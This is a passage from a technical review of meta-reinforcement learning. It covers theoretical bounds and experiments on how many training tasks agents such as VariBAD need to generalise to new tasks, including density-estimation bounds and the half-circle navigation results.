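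The constant $q$ also limits how quickly an agent can recognise its task. Each step can change the odds between two tasks by a factor of at most $q$, so if $q$ is close to 1 the agent learns almost nothing from a short trial. The bound is therefore tightest when the agent has little to gain from adapting, and loosest when one observation can identify the task. It is tighter if the tasks differ in only a few places. If the agent can visit those places at most $k$ times per episode, $D$ is about $q^{kT/H}$, where $T/H$ is the number of episodes. For tasks that differ only at a junction the agent passes once per episode, the exponent is the number of episodes rather than the number of steps.

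If there are only finitely many tasks, Tamar and colleagues can remove $D$ altogether. With $\lambda = N^{-1/3}$, and leaving out terms that vanish exponentially, their bound becomes

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2T}{N^{1/3}} + \sqrt{\frac{C_{\max}^2T^2}{2N\delta} + \frac{24\,C_{\max}^3T^3|A|}{\delta N^{2/3}P_{\min}}},$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest task. The horizon no longer appears as an exponent, and halving the bound takes eight times as many tasks. But $1/P_{\min}$ is at least as large as the number of tasks, so for the binary strings it is $2^T$ and the exponential is back in another form. For three-digit strings and 95% confidence, the bound drops below the maximum value of $C_{\max}T = 3$ only after about 3.6 million training tasks.

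### Simpler policies and more similar tasks

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of policies that can use the whole history. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies memoryless policies, which choose an action from only the current state and the step number. It gives an algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best such policy after training on a number of tasks proportional to $\ln(\mathcal{N})/\varepsilon^2$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is roughly the number of meaningfully different policies. $\ln(\mathcal{N})$ is not exponential in the horizon, since it grows in proportion to $H|S||A|$ for memoryless policies, apart from logarithmic factors, and in proportion to $d$ for smooth policies with $d$ adjustable parameters.

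The drawback is a weaker standard of comparison. In the binary-string problem, a memoryless policy sees only the last digit when it chooses, so even the best one may be poor. Ye and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of tasks, no policy can be close to optimal on every task without a chance to adapt, because different tasks require opposite actions.

For agents that can adapt, they propose an algorithm that learns a good policy for each sampled task and keeps a small collection that covers nearly all of them. In a new task, the agent runs the policy with the highest predicted return and discards it if the actual returns don't match the prediction. Its shortfall over $K$ test episodes, compared with an agent that knows the task, grows as $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}K}$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the smallest number of tasks that together have a probability of more than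 $1-1/\sqrt{K}$. Training requires a number of tasks proportional to $\mathcal{C}K$, so the horizon matters only if it increases the variety of tasks, as it does with the binary strings. The agent tests one complete policy at a time, so on the half-circle it would walk to one candidate spot after another and never learn to sweep the arc.

Ye and colleagues also show that training can help less as the trial gets longer. In some problems, once $K$ is large enough, even exact knowledge of the task distribution reduces the total shortfall by at most a constant factor, because by then the agent has learned the task from its own experience. A shortage of training tasks therefore matters most for agents that must adapt within a few episodes.

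Generalisation can be hard even when tasks are similar. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) prove that finding a good policy can take an impractical number of interactions even when the tasks have nearly the same rewards and transitions, and one policy is close to optimal from the starting state in all of them. The learner can sample any number of tasks without adding to that number of interactions, so the difficulty does not come from a shortage of tasks. The problem becomes tractable if the shared policy is close to optimal from every state and the tasks have the same deterministic transitions.

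Bounds can also be much tighter if they depend on what the learner found rather than on everything it could have found. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) describes a method that learns a probability distribution over policies. PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how far this distribution is from one fixed before training. The paper reports strong guarantees from fairly small samples, including an experiment with 100 training environments, which is a realistic number, though still more than the half-circle batches contain.

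### Training and test tasks from different distributions

All the bounds so far assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training batch. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, first published in October 2025, drops this assumption. It treats an agent as a set of shared parameters $\theta$, learned from training tasks $M_1,\dots,M_n$, which produce adapted parameters $\phi_i$ in task $M_i$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$ that reduces the weight of later rewards, the expected gap between training and test returns is at most

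$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{2D(P\Vert Q)} + \sqrt{\frac{2I(\theta;M_{1:n})}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sum_{i} I(\phi_i;M_i\mid\theta)}{n}}\right).$$

$D(P\Vert Q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the training distribution $P$ differs from the test distribution $Q$. It is zero if they are the same and, like $q$, can be infinite. More training tasks do not reduce it. The paper shows that the divergence is at most a sum of separate contributions from the starting states, the transitions and the rewards, so one can see which kind of change loosens the guarantee.

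$I(\theta;M_{1:n})$ is the information that the shared parameters contain about the particular training tasks, and it is large if the agent has memorised them. According to the paper, this term should shrink as $n$ grows, because the information is divided by the number of tasks.

The last term does not shrink in this way. It depends on how much information the adapted parameters contain about the current task, and the sum in the numerator gains an entry with every task. The paper concludes that some error remains even with unlimited training tasks and no change of distribution. The formula alone doesn't establish this, because it is an upper bound and the true gap may be much smaller. For any fixed way of adapting, the average return on $n$ tasks from the test distribution approaches the expected return as $n$ grows, so the gap disappears.

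The last term also makes the bound uninformative for any agent that adapts well. The discounted return cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, and this term alone reaches that value if the adapted parameters contain an average of 0.72 bits about the task, which is less than the one bit needed to tell two equally likely tasks apart.

Another result in the same paper covers agents that train on a broad range of tasks and then face only a narrow part of it. The bound divides by the number of relevant training tasks, not the total, so adding tasks unlike the target may not improve the guarantee. For example, if a robot will only need to open drawers, a hundred extra walking tasks may improve the guarantee less than a few more drawer tasks. Unrelated tasks might still help or harm an actual agent in ways that the bound does not capture.

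### Certifying an agent after training

None of these formulas predicts the return of a particular network trained on 20 tasks. In the problem with two states, two actions, two costs and three steps, the first upper bound is about six times the maximum possible regret at $N = 20$, so it rules out no level of performance. The bounds do show how guarantees improve with $N$ and what can go wrong in the worst case. Tamar and colleagues derive their regret bounds for the exact minimiser of the training objective, which training a real network may not find. They suggest that imperfect optimisation could even help, as it sometimes does in supervised learning.

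A developer can assess a particular agent by testing it on new tasks. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, turn such tests into a PAC guarantee. The developer chooses a performance threshold $B$, draws $n$ new tasks, and runs the finished policy many times in each. For each task, these runs give a cautious estimate of the policy's average performance, which exceeds the true average with only a small probability $\beta$. The method then uses the number of estimates below $B$ to calculate an $\varepsilon$ such that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the policy's average performance in a new task from the same distribution is at least $B$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

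The calculation has to allow for the chance that the $n$ tasks are unusually easy and the chance that the policy was lucky in its runs. The paper illustrates both with an agent that must take five steps along a row of cells and may slip at each step. The slip probability $p$ differs between tasks, and the true success rate on each task is $(1-p)^5$. With 250 tasks and 1,000 runs in each, the guaranteed figures at 99% confidence are close to the true ones, which are known in this example.

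Schnitzer and colleagues found similarly close guarantees for simulated walking robots of varying mass and size, and for an agent that had to visit coloured zones in a prescribed order. They compared the guarantees with estimates from 10 million runs per environment. The number of tests needed does not depend on the number of states or the size of the network, because the method uses only the test results. But the agents in these experiments did not have to work out which task they were in. The walking robots, for example, received their mass and size as inputs. Schnitzer and colleagues present the method as suitable for meta-RL too, where one test run could be a whole trial.

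Suppose, for simplicity, that the developer knows the policy's average performance in each of $n$ test tasks exactly, and that the policy passes all of them. If its true pass rate were $1-\varepsilon$, it would pass all $n$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives a lower bound on the pass rate, with 95% confidence, of 86% for 20 tasks and 98.5% for 200. The real method gives a somewhat lower bound because it also allows for errors in the performance estimates.

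The test tasks must be new, because the agent's results on its training tasks would be biased upwards. If a developer has only 40 tasks, each one set aside for certification is one fewer for training. The certificate also applies only to the finished agent, so it does not predict how much better the agent would have been if trained on more tasks.

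## How many tasks are enough: bounds from estimating the task distribution

The bounds for policies fitted to the training set grow exponentially with trial length, because the number of possible histories does. Rimon and colleagues avoid counting histories by having the learner first estimate the task distribution from the $N$ training tasks, then find the Bayes-optimal policy for that estimate. The number of training tasks this approach needs depends mainly on the task dimension.

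To estimate a distribution over tasks, the learner has to describe each task by a vector $\theta$ of $d$ numbers. A density $f(\theta)$ gives the relative probability of each task. On the half-circle, $\theta$ is the angle of the goal and $d=1$. In a problem with finitely many states, actions and costs, $\theta$ can list every transition and cost probability. With two of each, $\theta$ has 16 entries, eight of them redundant because probabilities add up to one.

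The theory assumes that the learner knows $\theta$ for every training task and can compute the exact Bayes-optimal policy for its estimate, but neither is usually true of a real agent.

### A small bump on each training task

Rimon and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each training task and averages the bumps. With bell-shaped (Gaussian) bumps of width $h$, the estimate is

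$$\hat f(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{(h\sqrt{2\pi})^d}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

As the width $h$ shrinks to zero, the estimated task distribution becomes the $N$-point prior. For any positive $h$, the estimate gives some probability to a new goal between two training goals, so an agent that uses the estimate as its prior can infer that goal.

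If the bumps are too wide, they blur real features of the distribution. If they are too narrow, the estimate depends too much on where the $N$ tasks happened to fall. A theorem by Jiang (2017) covers both errors. With probability at least $1-1/N$, the estimate is wrong at any point by at most

$$C'\left(h^{\alpha} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N h^d}}\right),$$

where $C'$ is a constant. The first term is the blur. The exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how smooth the true density is, and $\alpha=1$ means that its slope is limited. The second term is the effect of chance, and it is small when many training tasks lie under each bump.

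The two terms balance when $h$ is proportional to $(\ln N/N)^{1/(2\alpha+d)}$. For 20 goals on the half-circle with $\alpha=1$, this expression is about 0.53 radians, or 30 degrees. Neighbouring goals are about 9 degrees apart on average, so the bumps merge into a fairly smooth curve.

### From a wrong estimate to regret

Let $L(\theta,\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ in task $\theta$, which lies between 0 and $C_{\max}T$, and let $L_f(\pi)$ be its average over the density $f$. If the true density is replaced by the estimate, the average cost of any policy changes by at most

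$$|L_f(\pi)-L_{\hat f}(\pi)| \le \int L(\theta,\pi)\,|f(\theta)-\hat f(\theta)|\,d\theta \le C_{\max}T\,\lVert f-\hat f\rVert_1 = A.$$

Here $\lVert f-\hat f\rVert_1$ is the $L_1$ error, the total absolute difference between the two densities. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they do not overlap at all. Now let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for the estimate and $\pi^*$ the best for the true density. Then

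$$L_f(\hat\pi) \le L_{\hat f}(\hat\pi)+A \le L_{\hat f}(\pi^*)+A \le L_f(\pi^*)+2A.$$

The outer steps use the first inequality, and the middle step holds because no policy has a lower cost than $\hat\pi$ under the estimate. The regret is therefore at most $2C_{\max}T\lVert f-\hat f\rVert_1$.

This argument works for any way of estimating the distribution, and for finite or continuous states and actions. When tasks vary continuously, smoothing makes the guarantee possible. The argument gives no guarantee for the $N$-point prior in this case, because that prior puts all its probability on $N$ points that have zero probability under the true distribution, so its $L_1$ error is 2 however large $N$ is.

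Combining this result with Jiang's theorem gives the main bound of Rimon and colleagues. With probability at least $1-1/N$,

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le 2C_{\max}T\,|\Theta|\,C_d\left(\frac{\ln N}{N}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d}}.$$

Here $|\Theta|$ is the volume of the set of possible parameters, and $C_d$ is a constant that depends on the dimension, the smoothness of the density and the size of that set. Gaussian bumps extend past the edge of the set, but the learner can truncate them there and rescale the rest, which makes the constant larger.

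### The cost of each extra dimension

With $\alpha=1$, and ignoring the logarithm, the last factor shrinks as $N^{-1/(2+d)}$. Halving it takes $2^{2+d}$ times as many tasks:

| Task dimension | Example | Increase in training tasks needed to halve the rate term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A goal on an arc | 8 times |
| 2 | A goal anywhere in a disc | 16 times |
| 8 | Two states, two actions and two costs, with no further structure | 1,024 times |
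| 10 | Ten settings that vary independently | 4,096 times |

To halve the blur, the learner has to halve the width of the bumps, which shrinks each bump to $1/2^d$ of its former volume. It then needs $2^d$ times as many tasks to keep the same number under each bump. Halving the effect of chance as well requires four times as many again.

The bound for the regularised policies of Tamar and colleagues falls as $N^{-1/4}$ in any dimension $d$. The density-estimation bound falls at the same rate when $d=2$ and more slowly when $d$ is larger. However, it grows only linearly with the horizon $T$, so as a fraction of the maximum cost $C_{\max}T$ it does not depend on $T$. It also does not require every event to be possible in every task, as the regularised-policy bound does. Rimon and colleagues conclude that density estimation is better for long trials and low-dimensional tasks, and that policy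 regularisation seems preferable for short trials when its condition holds.

### A finite set of possible tasks

If there are only finitely many possible tasks, the learner doesn't need bumps. It can estimate each task's probability by that task's share of the training batch. The estimate is then the $N$-point prior itself, so the resulting guarantee applies to the policy that does best on the batch, with no smoothing or penalty. For $|\mathcal{M}|$ possible tasks and any $a$ between 0 and 1, Rimon and colleagues show that with probability at least $1-1/N^a$,

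$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le 2C_{\max}T\sqrt{\frac{2\left(a\ln(N\ln 2)+|\mathcal{M}|+1\right)}{N}}.$$

For the three-digit binary strings, this bound drops below the maximum cost at 95% confidence after about 95 training tasks, whereas the earlier stability bound needed 3.6 million. Much of the improvement comes from removing $P_{\min}$, the probability of the rarest task. A rare task contributes little to the $L_1$ error, even if it is absent from the batch.

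The bound is informative only if the number of training tasks, $N$, is more than about eight times the number of possible tasks. For strings of $T$ digits, this means $N$ must exceed about $8\times 2^T$, which is consistent with the proof that $2^T$ training tasks are not enough.

### Tasks that vary in fewer ways than their descriptions

A description with many numbers may exaggerate how much tasks differ. If ten measurements of a robot all rise and fall with its overall size, the tasks really vary in one dimension. Rimon and colleagues extend their method to such cases with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The learner reduces the training parameters to their $d'$ main directions, estimates the density there, and maps the result back to the original space. The regret is then at most

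$$2C_{\max}T\,|\Theta_L|\,C_{d'}\left(\frac{\ln N}{N}\right)^{\frac{\alpha'}{2\alpha'+d'}} + 2C_{\max}C_gT^2\sqrt{e_N+\varepsilon(d-d')}.$$

The first part is the earlier bound with $d'$ in place of $d$, and the volume $|\Theta_L|$ and smoothness $\alpha'$ of the reduced distribution. The second part is what the reduction adds to the bound. The term $e_N$ comes from finding the main directions with only $N$ tasks, and it shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. The term $\varepsilon(d-d')$ does not shrink with more tasks, because it comes from the variation in the discarded directions, each of which has variance at most $\varepsilon$.

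The constant $C_g$ limits how quickly a task's transition and cost probabilities change as its parameters change. The horizon is squared because a small difference between two tasks can alter what happens at any of the $T$ steps, and each change can affect all the costs that follow. The bound is therefore linear in the horizon only if this second part is negligible.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds only flat subspaces. If the half-circle goals were given as points in the plane, reducing them to one dimension would project the arc onto its diameter. The half-circle also has no finite $C_g$, because moving the goal slightly can change the reward at the edge of the goal region from certain to impossible. Rimon and colleagues chose PCA to keep the analysis simple and suggest non-linear methods in practice. *Uniform Convergence Rate of the Kernel Density Estimator* (2018) derives rates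 that adapt to the intrinsic dimension of the data, which would suit a curved set of tasks better.

Structure can also help when a task is a sequence of independent problems. *MAMBA* (Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that passes through several rooms, each with its own hidden goal. Estimating the joint distribution of all the goals would be a high-dimensional problem, but every training task provides one example of each room. If the learner estimates each room's distribution separately, the exponent depends only on the room with the most dimensions. For five rooms with one dimension each and $\alpha=1$, halving the rate term takes 8 times as many tasks instead of 128.

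The paper's experiments give this idea some indirect support. With four rooms, VariBAD's return rose from about 14 to 88 when its decoder had to predict only a short window around the current step instead of the whole trial. However, the results varied widely between runs. The comparison was also between decoders, so it does not test how performance depends on the number of training tasks.

### Acting on a wrong prior

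The inequality that links $L_1$ error to regret applies to an agent that computes the best policy for its estimate. Agents such as PEARL use posterior sampling instead, and for them a wrong prior can be more expensive. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study this mainly in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. They compare a posterior-sampling agent that has the wrong prior with one that has the right prior, and prove that the difference in total reward is at most

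$$2T^2 B\cdot \text{TV}(f,\hat f).$$

$B$ is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the $L_1$ error. The result also extends to partially observed decision problems, which include MDPs.

The bound contains $T^2$ because the two agents' behaviour can diverge at any step, so the probability of divergence grows in proportion to $T$, and the agent can then lose up to $BT$ in reward. The proof for Bayes-optimal policies avoids the $T^2$ because it doesn't require tracking the agent's behaviour. It relies on $\hat\pi$ being the best policy for the estimated task distribution, which a posterior-sampling agent's policy generally isn't.

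Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the squared horizon is unavoidable in the worst case. In their example, one of many ordinary actions gives a reward of nearly 1 and the rest give almost nothing. An extra action has a small probability $\epsilon$ of being the best of all. Otherwise its reward is very small, but the exact amount reveals which ordinary action is the good one. An agent with the right prior occasionally tries the extra action because it might be the best, and incidentally learns which ordinary action is good. An agent whose wrong prior rules out that possibility never tries the extra action and loses about $\epsilon T^2/2$ in total reward. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same wrong prior would try the extra action at once for the information.

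Not every algorithm is this stable. Simchowitz and colleagues mention one that always chooses a certain action if the prior gives that action any chance of being the best, so an arbitrarily small change in the prior can completely change its behaviour. Their guarantee covers only algorithms whose choices change gradually with the posterior.

The prior matters less in long trials, provided that it does not exclude the true task. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) cites a result by Liu and Li (2016) that the total regret of posterior sampling under a bad prior grows as $\sqrt{T/\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the prior probability of the true model. Under the $N$-point prior, $\rho$ is zero for every new task, so the result gives no guarantee on new tasks, however long the trial.

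The exponential dependence on dimension comes from assuming little about the distribution except that it is smooth. Simchowitz and colleagues show that far fewer tasks are enough if the distribution's general form is known. When the average rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with unknown means and covariances, halving the error takes four times as many tasks, and the number needed grows as the fourth power of the number of actions. In their experiment with six actions and ten steps per task, an agent that estimated both means and covariances from 5,000 tasks performed almost as well as one given the true prior. An agent that estimated only the means levelled off at a much lower performance.

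Measuring the $L_1$ error requires knowing the true distribution, which is unknown in practice. For a related class of bandit problems, *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) replaces this error with the learned model's prediction loss, which a developer can estimate on held-out tasks.

### The half-circle with 10 to 40 goals

These bounds don't give a useful number for the batches in the half-circle experiments. Strictly, the main bound doesn't apply to goals spread evenly along an arc, because it needs a smooth density and theirs drops abruptly to zero at the two ends. If we ignore the ends and otherwise choose the most favourable values, $C_d$ is about 29.6 and $|\Theta|$ is $\pi$. With 10 goals, the bound on regret is then about 114 times the largest possible total cost. It is about 99 times that cost with 20 goals and 84 times with 40, and falls below it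 only at about 120 million goals.

The constants are so large partly because Jiang's theorem has to hold for every sufficiently smooth density, at every point and for a range of bump widths at once. Rimon and colleagues then multiply the worst error at any single point by the length of the arc, as though the estimate were equally wrong everywhere.

A learner can do much better if it knows that the goals are spread evenly between two angles and only has to estimate those angles. It can use the outermost training goals as its estimates. With $N$ training goals, an average fraction $2/(N+1)$ of the arc lies outside them, and the $L_1$ error is twice that fraction. The inequality for Bayes-optimal policies then limits the average regret to 73% of the maximum with 10 goals, 38% with 20 and 20% with 40.

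Even these figures are probably far too high, because the inequality is derived as if every error in the estimate caused the maximum loss. On the half-circle, most errors reduce performance only slightly. If the estimate made goals on the left twice as likely as goals on the right, the agent would start its sweep on the left and waste a few steps when the goal was on the right. It would fail completely only if the estimate gave part of the arc so little probability that searching there no longer seemed worthwhile.

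## Navigation experiments with 10 to 40 training tasks

The regret bounds are uninformative for batches of 40 goals or fewer, so the evidence about such batches comes from experiments. In *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) varied the number of training tasks in bandit problems and in several navigation problems for simulated robots. Rimon and colleagues (2022) tested agents trained on such batches on the half-circle, to accompany their density-estimation theory.

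### Four batch sizes on the half-circle

Rimon and colleagues trained every part of VariBAD on one batch of $N$ goals, drawn at the start of each run. They tried batches of 10, 20, 30 and 40 goals and measured the average return on 50 other goals.

The agent has two episodes of 100 steps in each task, which is ample time to sweep the arc at the step size Dorfman and colleagues used. The networks are small. The encoder has a recurrent layer of 128 units and outputs a task latent of five numbers, although a single angle specifies the task.

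Reinforcement-learning results vary a lot from run to run, so Rimon and colleagues averaged 15 runs with different random seeds and plotted the range containing the middle half of the runs. Each run draws its own set of training goals at the start, so some of this spread can come from a lucky or unlucky draw rather than from the training itself.

The agents trained on ten goals failed to generalise to new ones, while those trained on 40 performed near-optimally. The success at 40 shows that these networks can represent the search strategy and can learn it with this training procedure, which rules out some other explanations for the failure at ten.

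A lack of coverage explains only part of the failure with ten training tasks. Rimon and colleagues attribute it to sparse task sampling, but by the earlier geometric calculation, even an agent that checked only the training goal locations would find the reward in most new tasks. Some of the lost return may therefore come from agents that reached the reward but then misinterpreted it or moved away.

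### VariBAD Dream

Rimon and colleagues also tested whether smoothing the task distribution helps a real agent. VariBAD doesn't receive the angle of each training goal, as their theory would require, so they used its task latents instead. The resulting algorithm, VariBAD Dream, works as follows:

1. It runs plain VariBAD for 5,000 iterations, because an untrained encoder and decoder would produce meaningless tasks.
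2. From then on, whenever the agent finishes an episode in a training task, the algorithm stores the encoder's last latent in a pool. By that point the agent has usually learned as much about the task as it is going to.
3. Every three iterations, it fits a kernel density estimate to the pool.
4. It samples new latents from this density. Each one defines a synthetic task, which Rimon and colleagues call a dream environment.
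5. As the agent moves around in a dream environment, the decoder takes the sampled latent and the agent's position and predicts the reward. The agent receives the reward but not the latent, so it has to search for the goal as usual.
6. The policy trains on the dream environments and the real training tasks together.

In principle, the decoder can also generate a dream environment's transitions. Rimon and colleagues used it only for rewards because this worked better. This has no drawback on the half-circle, where the agent moves the same way in every task.

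The stored latents are an imperfect substitute for the true parameters. If the agent never finds the goal during an episode, the last latent represents only a guess about its location, but is still added to the pool. Rimon and colleagues' released code includes an option to build the density with an oracle policy instead, which would avoid this problem in a simulator where the goals are known.

Suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of the policy's experience comes from dream environments. The policy is then trained for the prior

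$$(1-\rho)\,\hat P_N + \rho\,\hat f,$$

where $\hat P_N$ is the $N$-point prior and $\hat f$ is the distribution of dream tasks. If the decoder places some dream goals between the training goals, the agent benefits from searching the gaps and from staying where a reward appears, even if no training goal is there.

This prior is too far from the true distribution for the theory's regret bound to be informative. A share $1-\rho$ of its probability is on $N$ points, so its $L_1$ error is at least $2(1-\rho)$. With 20 training goals, four of the 16 parallel environments were dreams, so $\rho$ was about 0.25 and the error was at least 1.5 out of a maximum of 2. With an error that large, the regret bound exceeds the largest possible cost, so the experiment tests whether smoothing helps in practice rather than whether the bound holds.

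### Results with dream environments

VariBAD Dream helped only with the two middle batch sizes. The table also gives the average distance between neighbouring training goals along an arc of radius 1, which is the arc's length divided by $N+1$.

| Training goals | Average distance between neighbours | Plain VariBAD on new goals | VariBAD Dream on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | Failed to generalise | Failed about equally |
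| 20 | 0.15 | Lower return than VariBAD Dream | Higher return |
| 30 | 0.10 | Lower return than VariBAD Dream | Higher return |
| 40 | 0.08 | Near-optimal | No advantage left to gain |

Rimon and colleagues call the improvement modest but consider it notable because the dream environments helped even though VariBAD's training already includes several features that discourage overfitting. The two algorithms differ in only one component, so the comparison at each batch size is fair.

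The improvement is harder to compare between batch sizes because Rimon and colleagues increased the number of dream environments from four to six out of 16 when they used 30 training goals. They reasoned that a larger batch produces better latents and a more reliable density estimate. Any change in the benefit between 20 and 30 goals could therefore come from the larger batch or from the larger share of dreams.

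The failure at ten goals points to a limit of the method. The encoder and decoder that generate the dream environments are trained on the same $N$ goals as the policy. When neighbouring goals are far apart, the decoder has little training data to show which task a latent halfway between them should represent, and it may well produce a blurred reward or a copy of the nearest training goal. The density can give new latents some probability, but it can't ensure that the decoder turns them into realistic tasks. Rimon and colleagues plotted the rewards of dream environments only for agents with 20 training goals, so it is unclear whether the dreams were worse with ten.

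### Averaging latents instead

VariBAD Dream might have done better simply because training a policy on more varied tasks of any kind would help. Rimon and colleagues ran a comparison that bears on this, replacing the density estimate with a version of mixup, which creates new training examples by averaging existing ones. They drew $N$ weights that add up to one from a Dirichlet distribution in which all combinations are equally likely, and used them to average $N$ latents from the training tasks. With both 20 and 30 goals, the density estimate led to higher returns on new goals than mixup did.

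They suggest that the shape of the task distribution may be responsible. The average of two goals on an arc lies inside the arc, where no real goal can be. The midpoint between the two ends of the half-circle, for instance, is the agent's starting position. If two goals are more than about 74 degrees apart, as about a third of random pairs are, their midpoint is more than 0.2 from the arc, so an agent anywhere on the arc would receive no reward for a goal placed there. Goals drawn from a narrow distribution around a training goal stay close to the arc. In the earlier experiments that inspired the comparison, the goals filled a rectangle, and the average of two points in a rectangle is always in the rectangle too.

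This explanation assumes that the latents are arranged like the goals. If the encoder instead represented each goal by its angle, the average of two latents would correspond to an angle in between, which is a valid goal. Rimon and colleagues did not report how their latents were arranged, but they compared the dream environments by plotting the predicted rewards. The density estimate produced tasks that were much more realistic and more varied than those from mixup.

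The lack of variety has a simpler cause, independent of the arc's shape. An average of many latents is usually close to their centre. With these random weights, the average has $1/(N+1)$ of the original latents' variance, so the synthetic latents have only about 22% of the original standard deviation with 20 goals and about 18% with 30. If the latents were positions in the plane, nearly all the synthetic goals would lie in a small cluster around a point 0.64 from the centre of the half-circle. The policy would in effect train on one extra task again and again, and a goal at that point would not be realistic.

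Averaging random pairs would keep about four fifths of the spread, although many of those averages would still fall off the arc. The comparison therefore shows that this particular averaging method works less well than density estimation on an arc, but it is weaker evidence about averaging in general. It does not show how much of the benefit comes from fitting a density. The released code can sample latents from VariBAD's own learned prior instead, but the paper does not include that comparison.

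### The same question with other robots

Humplik and colleagues designed their experiments mainly to test whether extra information during training helps an agent learn. They assume that the designer of the training tasks knows each task's details, such as the goal's position, and can use them as labels. The agent never receives these labels at test time.

The baseline is a recurrent network similar to RL². A second agent adds a belief network, trained by supervised learning to predict the task label from the agent's history. The policy receives the belief network's internal features as an extra input. Like VariBAD's encoder, the belief network encodes the task, but it learns from the true task description rather than by predicting rewards.

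Humplik and colleagues also tested an information bottleneck, which limits how much a network can retain about its history. The network has to pass its summary of the history, $z$, through a noisy layer, and it pays a penalty for every bit of information that gets through. For the belief network, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log b(w\mid z)\right] - \lambda\, D\big(q(z\mid h)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big).$$

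The first term rewards accurate predictions $b$ of the task label $w$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the summary's distribution after history $h$ and pure noise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Trained this way, the network should keep what helps it predict the label and drop incidental details of particular training episodes. The policy and the network that estimates future rewards have similar layers.

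In another half-circle environment, a simulated rolling ball has to find a target on a semicircle with a radius of three metres. Each time it reaches the target, it earns a reward of 1 and returns to the centre. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent that remembers the target can collect the reward many times. Humplik and colleagues tested their agents on 1,000 new targets and found that about 20 training tasks were enough for "reasonable generalization", though they set no numerical threshold for this.

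Humplik and colleagues then replaced the ball with a four-legged robot that has 12 degrees of freedom. Agents with a belief network again did better than the baseline when trained on 100 tasks, but with smaller training sets the results were not very stable as the number of tasks changed. They think this is probably because they had not tuned the algorithm for this robot. The robot has to learn to walk as well as to search, so a low return on new targets may have little to do with generalisation. They also ran each setting only three times, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the number of tasks from chance.

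In another environment, the goal could be anywhere in a six-by-six square, so the task dimension was two. The agents needed about 100 training tasks to generalise reliably. This fits the prediction from density estimation that extra dimensions require more tasks, but the square also differed from the semicircle in other ways. Its rewards were random, could come only every second step, and were more frequent near the goal. The agent was also shown the goal's location in half of the training episodes to make learning easier.

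### When task dimension is a poor guide

Results on bandit problems suggest that high-dimensional tasks do not always need large training sets. Humplik and colleagues gave their agents 100 pulls on a machine with five or 20 arms. Each arm's probability of paying out was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the task dimension equalled the number of arms. They trained agents on 10, 30 and 100 such machines and compared the agents' returns on training tasks and new ones. The task labels made learning faster, but no agent generalised significantly better than the others.

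Humplik and colleagues conclude that fewer than 100 tasks were enough in every environment except one, which was not a bandit. In a 20-dimensional problem, the density-estimation bound would require about four million times as many tasks to halve its rate term. Bandits probably don't need this many tasks because the arms are independent and follow the same distribution, so each machine with 20 arms provides 20 examples of an arm. Trying several arms and returning to those that give the most reward also works on every machine, so an agent that learns this rule does not need to estimate the full distribution over machines.

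The exception was a task with a grid of nine tiles, where the rolling ball had to visit up to four neighbouring tiles in a hidden order. The tiles lit up as long as the ball followed the order, and touching a wrong tile switched them all off. Agents trained on 90% of the 704 possible sequences, or about 634, still did much worse on the remaining sequences than on the training ones. Humplik and colleagues also tried 70% and 80%, and concluded that good generalisation would need many more tasks than the grid can provide.

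An agent that reasoned from the $N$-point prior would have this problem. After discovering the first three tiles of a new sequence, it would try each tile that had come fourth in a training sequence but rule out the correct one, because that combination never appeared in training. On the half-circle, an agent that mistakes a new goal for a neighbouring one still gets close to the reward, but here a neighbouring tile is wrong. Humplik and colleagues did not test whether their agents failed for this reason.

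The choice of label mattered more in this environment. Agents that learned to predict the sequence of tiles overfitted least. Agents that learned to predict an expert's actions overfitted badly, as did those that learned to predict a vector that a separate network had learned for each training task. The agents with learned vectors were much better than the baseline on training tasks but barely better on new ones. Parts of one tile sequence recur in others, so predicting it can help the network learn about tasks it has not seen, whereas a vector learned for one task may have no such structure.

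The information bottleneck significantly improved performance on the tile task. It also helped in a simpler problem where the ball had to choose between two targets that gave rewards at random. Humplik and colleagues trained the agents on 100 tasks in which the two targets' reward probabilities were far apart, then tested them on new tasks where the probabilities were closer together and the better target was harder to identify. The baseline's performance varied between runs. The baseline with the bottleneck and the agents with a belief network both performed about as well as Thompson sampling, even on these out-of-distribution tasks. But the bottleneck often speeds up learning too, so a higher return on new tasks does not necessarily mean a smaller generalisation gap.

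### How far the numbers carry over

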